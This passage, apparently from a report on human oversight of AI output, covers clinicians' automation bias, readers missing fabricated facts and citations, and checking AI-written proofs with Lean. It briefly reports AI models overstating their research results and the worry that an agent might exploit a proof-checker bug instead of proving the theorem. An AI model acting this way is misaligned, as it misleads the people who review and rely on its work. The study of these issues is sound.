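After statistical adjustment, the difference in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on the cases with wrong advice was probably about twice as large as the difference in the table, because both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still.

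The training evidently did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

Physicians also make mistakes that happen to match the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested possible diagnoses, which the doctor could see in some consultations but not in others.

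When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion may therefore have caused only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Counting every match as automation bias would have made the problem look about three times as large.

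The assistant also helped doctors include the correct diagnosis among up to three answers, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably favoured the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

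An explanation gives a doctor more to check, but also more reasons to believe a wrong answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI answer in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the answers.

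| Form of the AI's answer | Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.)

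Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the other two formats were small enough that they could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning lets radiologists find where the AI went wrong, while a list of five diagnoses makes them less likely to consider one that isn't listed.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so some of the wrong diagnoses in the list format may have been more tempting. On the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists did about equally well with the list (95.8%) and the step-by-step reasoning (94.0%). But step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a separate analysis, which covered all the cases and adjusted for whether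 GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

The radiologists also may not have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty explanation, 94% of them still gave that diagnosis, slightly more than when the explanation was sound. This helped their accuracy, but it suggests that they judged the conclusion more than the steps. The programmers in FindTheFlaws also tended to miss a faulty argument when its conclusion was right.

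In a Chinese study of rare blood diseases, seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning did not help doctors overcome its mistakes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians five real hospital cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis on their own, answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and gave a third answer after seeing the AI's reasoning.

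The list raised the average score, mainly among recently qualified doctors and those outside haematology, the study of blood diseases. Both groups did worse than the haematologists before seeing the list, but afterwards their scores did not differ significantly. The reasoning did not raise scores significantly further.

These benefits largely disappeared when the list lacked the correct diagnosis. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included the correct diagnosis (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868), and they were no lower after the physician had read the reasoning. An interval this wide is typical of a small study in which one group has almost nobody in it.

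Yu and colleagues describe lists that omit the correct diagnosis as misleading, but their main measure combines answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse. Such lists give physicians little chance to improve their answers, so much of the effect could be a missed benefit rather than harm. The physicians rated these lists poorly, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

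Reasoning helped in one study and not in the other, possibly because the two tasks required different knowledge. Radiologists who doubt a step can look at the scan again, and 80% of the cases in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment needed only textbook knowledge. A doctor can reject a plausible but wrong list of rare blood diseases only by thinking of a disease they may never have seen.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

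The best-known evidence on experience comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one they saw a suggested rating, with no accompanying text that could persuade them. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

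| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still failed more than half the time. The experiment doesn't show how large these effects would be in everyday screening because, as Sánchez notes, 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the ratings.

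Experience gave stronger protection against false AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulges in the brain's blood vessels. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the most experienced.

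The difference between the two tasks may matter. An expert can look at the spot an aneurysm mark points to and recognize a normal vessel, whereas a BI-RADS rating is an overall judgment with no single place to check. However, the aneurysm study is small, with only 30 readings of the falsely marked scans in each group.

Experienced readers can also go wrong when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A written answer can also be wrong by omission, for example if it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, and reviewers who check only what it states won't find the error.

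Physicians also defer to human experts in this way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI.

### What can a less accurate reviewer add?

Even before the latest systems, physicians often failed to benefit from an AI that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 US physicians work through difficult written cases and gave a random half of them access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

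The gap has since become much wider on some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

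These percentages measure diagnosis without AI help. The physicians did not review MAI-DxO's answers, so the 36% does not mean that they would miss 64% of its errors. They were also not the doctors who would normally handle the hardest cases; Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a Doctor"), cites the objection that hospitals refer such patients to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

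A doctor who always kept their own diagnosis would be right 36% of the time, while one who always deferred to the AI would be right 83% of the time. Reviewing the AI's diagnoses therefore improves on always deferring only if the doctor corrects wrong ones more often than they overrule right ones.

Suppose the AI diagnoses 1,000 of these hard cases, 830 correctly and 170 wrongly. A reviewer with a miss rate of 40% rejects 102 of the wrong diagnoses. If the reviewer then finds the right diagnosis 36% of the time, the review corrects about 37 cases. But rejecting just 5% of the correct diagnoses would lose about 42, so the review would do slightly more harm than good. The 36% is a guess here, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be harder or easier for a doctor than the rest.

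The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study faced a milder version of this problem. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases. The radiologists rejected its diagnosis in 6% to 9% of the assessments where it was right and in 70% of those where it was wrong. If they rejected 8% of the right diagnoses, then in 1,000 assessments they would reject 64 right diagnoses and about 139 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis improved accuracy only if they then found the correct one, and they would need to do so in 46% of those 139 cases to match GPT-4's accuracy. They evidently did not, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

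A doctor who doubts the AI's diagnosis can order another test or ask a specialist instead of substituting their own, though, so a false alarm adds expense or delay rather than causing a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers can also catch many errors without being better diagnosticians than the AI. For example, they can catch a dangerous prescription by comparing a drafted reply with the patient's list of allergies.

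Such a reviewer has a harder time confirming that a difficult diagnosis is right. Sánchez suggests that doctors who use AI well form their own hypotheses before consulting it, so that they treat its answer as one piece of evidence. A doctor's agreement with the AI is more informative when the doctor reached the diagnosis independently than when they had already seen the AI's answer. But in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestion made the same mistake 39% of the time, so a doctor and an AI can agree independently and both be wrong.

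## How often do readers miss false facts and invented sources?

A false date or an invented source looks just like a real one, so readers usually have to look it up to find the error. In a 2025 experiment with planted errors, non-experts who preferred one of two answers chose the more accurate one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Court filings and medical journals show that professionals also miss invented sources, but they don't show how often this happens.

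### Why facts take longer to check than code

To check an AI answer about history or law, a reader has to find a reliable source for each claim, whereas a programmer can test code by running it. One sentence often contains several claims. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) includes an AI answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa in which a single sentence gives the tower's height, its number of storeys, and the number and position of its bells, any of which could be wrong independently. A less accurate answer to the same question gives the tower nine storeys instead of eight and suggests sabotage as a possible cause of the tilt, in between correct statements about its age and style.

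In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) show how much work a full check takes. They split 170 AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media into single claims, an average of 11.3 per answer. Three professional annotators then checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 per answer. Only 7% of the collected pages supplied evidence for a verdict.

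Even then, the pages neither supported nor contradicted 29% of the claims. The researchers excluded PDF files and unapproved sites, so a broader search might have settled some of these. For 46% of the questions, such as whether an app is available for a new device, the right answer could change over time. A reader who relies on an old page may therefore reject a correct answer.

Readers could save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question, which made up a quarter of the total. But of the 250 claims that the annotators found to be false, only 70 were of this kind. Most of the others were in supporting details, which can still matter if somebody repeats them. (The answers came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the number of false claims says little about current ones.)

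### SAFE and the reliability of crowd raters

In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues tried to automate this work in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses a language model to split an answer into single facts and rewrite each one so it makes sense on its own. It drops facts irrelevant to the question and searches the web for the rest. The model then labels each fact as supported or not supported by the search results.

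The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts from AI-written biographies that crowd raters had already labelled. SAFE agreed with the raters on 72% of them. The researchers then checked 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves on the open web, and judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the raters right in 19.

If that sample is typical, the raters mislabelled about 23% of all the facts (81% of the 28% in dispute), plus any where they and SAFE agreed on the wrong label. This figure includes true facts that the raters rejected, so it is not a miss rate. The comparison also favoured SAFE. The raters used only Wikipedia, so a rater who correctly found no support there could be marked wrong because support existed elsewhere on the web. SAFE's developers also settled the disagreements themselves.

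### Choosing between two answers

Findeis and colleagues planted the errors, so they had firmer reference labels. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, with each answer roughly five or eight sentences long. The researchers then changed one answer in each pair to include one to three errors, such as wrong numbers, names or dates, and tried to keep its style the same. Three non-expert annotators compared the answers.

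The annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they chose an answer, they picked the one without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Counting ties, they picked that answer in about 63% of all judgments and the one with planted errors in about 19%. Raters without AI help in a Google DeepMind study had similar accuracy on a different task, judging 75.1% of single sentences correctly.

Some of the right choices were probably luck. If the 19% who picked the worse answer noticed no error and guessed, about as many others should have guessed right. That would leave only about 44% of judgments in which the annotator had spotted something wrong. This estimate is rough because annotators may also have preferred an answer for being clearer. The better answers could also contain natural errors, because the researchers corrected only the obvious ones.

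Findeis and colleagues also gave AI judges a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt, the tool raised agreement only from 78% to 80%. Both scores with the tool were higher than the human score. However, the AI judges and the tool are now old.

### How three academics judged fluent answers

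*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) explored how readers come to accept false statements, which scores like these don't show. It was a small qualitative study at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. The six participants, four doctoral candidates and two professors who work on communication technology, were members of the research team. One managed the process and removed the chatbots' names from the answers. Three evaluated the answers, and the other two also evaluated them, then analysed the three evaluators' scores and comments.

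The team gave ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat 23 prompts over three rounds. The first ten were about real events, the next seven were about everyday problems, and the last six were trick prompts about things that did not exist.

One trap question was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that the charter does not exist, but still listed changes, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators objected to the list.

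The evaluators also let more ordinary problems pass. Le Chat's plan for a mid-May trip to Japan included three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind. DeepSeek's travel plan for a meeting allowed spare time before departure but none on arrival, and gave no source for its choice of service, but it still received mostly good marks.

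Oliveira and colleagues think the evaluators mentally filled gaps in fluent answers, resolved contradictions and treated speculation as reasonable elaboration. The evaluators also seem to have skimmed for key words, so an answer that named the right country or institution seemed relevant even when the connections it made were wrong. They gave credit for polished presentation and long lists of references, regardless of the references' quality. When ChatGPT answered a question about laws against AI in public schools with links to Reddit posts and missing pages, the evaluators still valued the answer's detail.

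The researchers inferred these habits from scores and comments, so they may have misread some of them. An evaluator who wrote nothing about an error could have noticed it and thought it unimportant. The study had only three evaluators, all from one institution, and did not count the errors they found and missed, so it gives no miss rate. It also did not compare these answers with less fluent ones, so it cannot show that fluency caused the lapses. Tiredness is another possible cause, because the participants found the workload overwhelming. A copying mistake also prevented the team from assessing citations in the first round.

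The UNESCO example is still informative because the evaluators were experienced readers who knew the purpose of the study. Gemini's warning that the charter didn't exist may have made the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy, though the study did not test this.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check what they sign, since a judge can fine them for citing a case that does not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

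Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves rather than legal professionals, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The remaining 18% are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group is more prone to error, because they do not account for how many filings each group produces or how often it uses AI.

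The best-known example of lawyers failing to catch invented sources is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case from 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two defended them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had consciously avoided the truth.

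An invented case is hard to spot by reading a brief but easy to catch by looking up the citation, so when one appears in a filing, usually nobody checked. Adding reviewers doesn't help if each relies on the others to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge fined two of them but not the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

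Charlotin's count cannot give a miss rate because it leaves out invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that no judge or opponent noticed. It also rarely shows whether a lawyer checked a citation and was fooled or never checked it. Charlotin told Robert that the number of cases is not that large, all things considered.

Charlotin's case count has also been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and the latest figures could still rise as more decisions come to light.

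### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

The trend in medical journals is the opposite. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of references by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues. It covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The researchers used an automated system to check the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

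Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Practical Neurology. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, then to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

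The researchers could not tell from the audit who or what had invented the references. Careless use of AI is one explanation, but some of the references could come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, and the researchers link it to the spread of AI writing tools.

The audit probably undercounted fabricated references. It left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and invented papers may be more common among them. The researchers also estimated how many of the references their system flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed.

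All 4,046 references got past the authors, editors and any peer reviewers. As with the court filings, this count can't give a miss rate, because journals don't publish how many invented references they catch before publication. A reviewer who judges a paper's methods may never look up its references.

Looking up every reference by hand would be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Invented references are often correctly formatted, with real researchers' names and plausible dates, according to the letter excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, so a reviewer can't tell by looking which ones to check. The papers in the audit had about 51 references each, so at the early 2026 rate a reviewer would have to look up some 14,000 references to find one affected paper. Software can do this with far less work, and a commentary on the audit recommends that journals check references automatically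 when authors submit a paper.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

An automatic lookup can confirm that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, Gemini described an AI and democracy summit in Brussels that never took place. The references were credible pages on related subjects, so a reader who only checked that the links worked would have found nothing wrong.

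Lawyers can make this kind of error while correcting another. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the lawyer who filed it admitted to revising it with AI without verifying the citations, and submitted a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks, but the new brief still described the cases inaccurately. A reader had to compare the brief with the decisions to notice this, which the defendants did before objecting again.

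## How often do experts miss flaws in AI proofs and research?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often experts miss flaws in AI-written proofs and research, because the known flaws are mostly the ones that somebody caught. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Software can now check every step of a suitably written proof, but a person still has to confirm that the proof establishes the intended theorem.

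### Why one false step is hard to find

Each step of a mathematical proof has to follow from earlier steps or from known results, so one false step can invalidate everything after it. Here is a short proof that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every number x except 0:

1. No square is negative, so (x − 1)² ≥ 0.
2. Multiplying out the square gives x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0.
3. Adding 2x to both sides gives x² + 1 ≥ 2x.
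4. Dividing both sides by x gives x + 1/x ≥ 2.

The claim is false for every negative number. If x is −1, for example, the sum is −2. The mistake is in step 4, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. The first three steps are true for all numbers, and the proof would be correct if the claim were only about positive ones. The algebra looks right, and a reader who tries 2, 10 and 1/2 gets 2.5, 10.1 and 2.5, all of which fit the claim.

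A few more test values would have exposed this error. Many research theorems are about objects too abstract or large to test this way, so the reader has to follow the argument, which may be very long. If each step of a 1,000-step proof has a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At one minute per step, checking them takes nearly 17 hours. A reader who wrongly doubts 1% of the valid steps will also investigate about ten of them needlessly.

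Most proofs also rely on other proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians can't personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. That habit helps little in judging a large batch of papers by an unreleased AI model.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published such a batch on 6 October 2026, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is a famous problem in geometry.

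Human mathematicians have made fatal mistakes on closely related questions. Tomohide Terasoma posted *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* online in 2002 and withdrew it ten days later with an apology, writing "Please forget our result!!"

The three manuscripts, about 0.4% of the 722, are only those in which somebody found a fatal error within a day. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal for research at this level. Nobody knows how many errors remain in the collection.

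Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and a reader can sometimes confirm a counterexample by direct calculation. Most of the other results are general proofs, which are harder to check because a reader has to follow them from beginning to end.

Unclear writing makes flaws harder to find because a reader can't easily tell whether a step is false or just badly explained. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe the manuscripts as sometimes difficult to understand, with incomplete citations, and invite other mathematicians to help revise them.

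About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. That is weak evidence that the code made a difference, because all three failed due to a single error and more than half of the collection had no code.

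### First Proof

Experts had a better chance of judging AI proofs in First Proof, a February 2026 exercise, because they already had correct proofs for comparison. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. AI companies and others had about a week to attempt the questions before the organizers released the answers.

OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's ten proofs were probably correct, but within about a week it had changed its mind about one of them, the proof for the second problem. In *Our First Proof submissions*, the company attributes the change to the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Google DeepMind also submitted proofs, and the experts it consulted did not all agree on whether its answer to the eighth problem was correct.

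One reversal among six proofs is too little data to estimate a miss rate, but the conditions for catching errors were about as good as they get. Many mathematicians were looking at only ten problems, and the people who set them knew the answers. An error in one of the less famous manuscripts from October could take much longer to find.

### AI research that experts rejected

Experts have caught faults in AI-written research on AI. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

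In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished human research. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The reviewers in both studies had advantages that most reviewers lack. Epoch AI could compare each write-up with the measured improvement and with a human method known to work. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were authors who had already worked on the same questions. A journal reviewer usually sees a question that nobody has answered before, and may have no practical way to repeat the experiments. These studies therefore show that experts can catch faulty AI research under favourable conditions, but not how often they would in ordinary peer review.

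### When expert opinion is the only reference label

A reviewer can, in principle, settle a dispute about a proof by checking every step. For many other questions, the reference label is only the opinion of one or more experts, and experts disagree.

GPQA, a 2023 dataset by Rein and colleagues that FindTheFlaws later drew on, contains 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be very hard. Other experts in the same fields chose the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that those experts recognized in hindsight. The remaining disagreements could be errors by the experts who answered, errors in the official answers, or questions without a single right answer.

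Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from 2025, had similar problems. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, examined its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organizers later estimated that about 18% of a similar group of questions had problems.

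One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Only a few atoms of it have ever existed, each for about a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an author's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

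If 18% of the official answers are wrong, even somebody who knows every correct answer will score at most 82%.

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgments that even a careful check might not settle. The task was to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best AI model they tested agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Because there were only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

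The 77% measures how often people agreed with the labels, which may also be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and that the labels and the human judges are equally reliable but make independent mistakes. If each picks the better proposal with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For them to agree 77% of the time, *p* must be about 87%. By the same reasoning, the best model would be right about 64% of the time.

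Experts' mistakes are probably not independent, though. If people in a field overrate the same fashionable method, they'll agree with each other and all be wrong. High agreement would then show only that they share the same standards. To find out whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

### What a proof checker guarantees

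Mathematicians can avoid some of these problems by writing proofs in a form that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. It is the most popular such language among mathematicians and has a large library of proved results called Mathlib. Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean was usually a major project. Taylor now uses AI to help with the translation when checking new papers, and has published instructions for other mathematicians.

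Lean reduces a proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. The false proof about x + 1/x would fail at step 4, which divides both sides of the inequality by x. The library rule for that step requires a proof that x is positive, which the author could not supply because the only condition on x is that it is not 0. A correct kernel would therefore reject the proof, even if a human reader had overlooked the missing condition.

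A proof's length doesn't weaken this guarantee, but checking a long proof can take a lot of computing power. In 2026 Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 13 million lines of Lean code. According to Xena, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic temporarily gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is itself a program, so a bug in it could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that such bugs had been rare for many years, but that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

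Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several programs written by different people, since these are unlikely to share the same bug. There are now 36 such checkers. Breitner also created one that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

These checkers had an important test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It contained 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

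- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
- The proved theorem is the right one. Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

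People could be confident in the result without reading 17 million lines. Only the statement needed expert judgment. It is short, and experts had examined it before the proof existed.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Statements are not always so easy to check. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Somebody who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof could succeed.

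A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone instead writes that for every such number *n* there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if *p* and *q* are both prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*. This sounds like the conjecture, but it can be proved trivially by choosing 4 for both *p* and *q*. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false, which makes the whole statement logically true. A checker would correctly accept this proof, even though it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

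The Lean code that comes with a paper can also fail to state the paper's main theorem. Xena reports that this is true for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or about 13%. One manuscript is presented as a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

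According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still lacked some of the necessary checks. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

How much work this takes depends on how many of the concepts already have trusted definitions. The Riemann hypothesis needed no new definitions, but one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An expert has to understand all the relevant definitions to know what the statement means, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

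The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Most of these groups belong to infinite families, but 26 "sporadic" ones do not. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had produced a formal proof of the classification. The definitions needed to state the theorem, including those of the sporadic groups, take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena notes that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

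Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning works less well for definitions that are too broad. If one of them accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless, and easy to prove. Nobody has suggested that Axiom's code has such a flaw, but ruling it out requires reading the definitions.

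### Errors in published proofs and software

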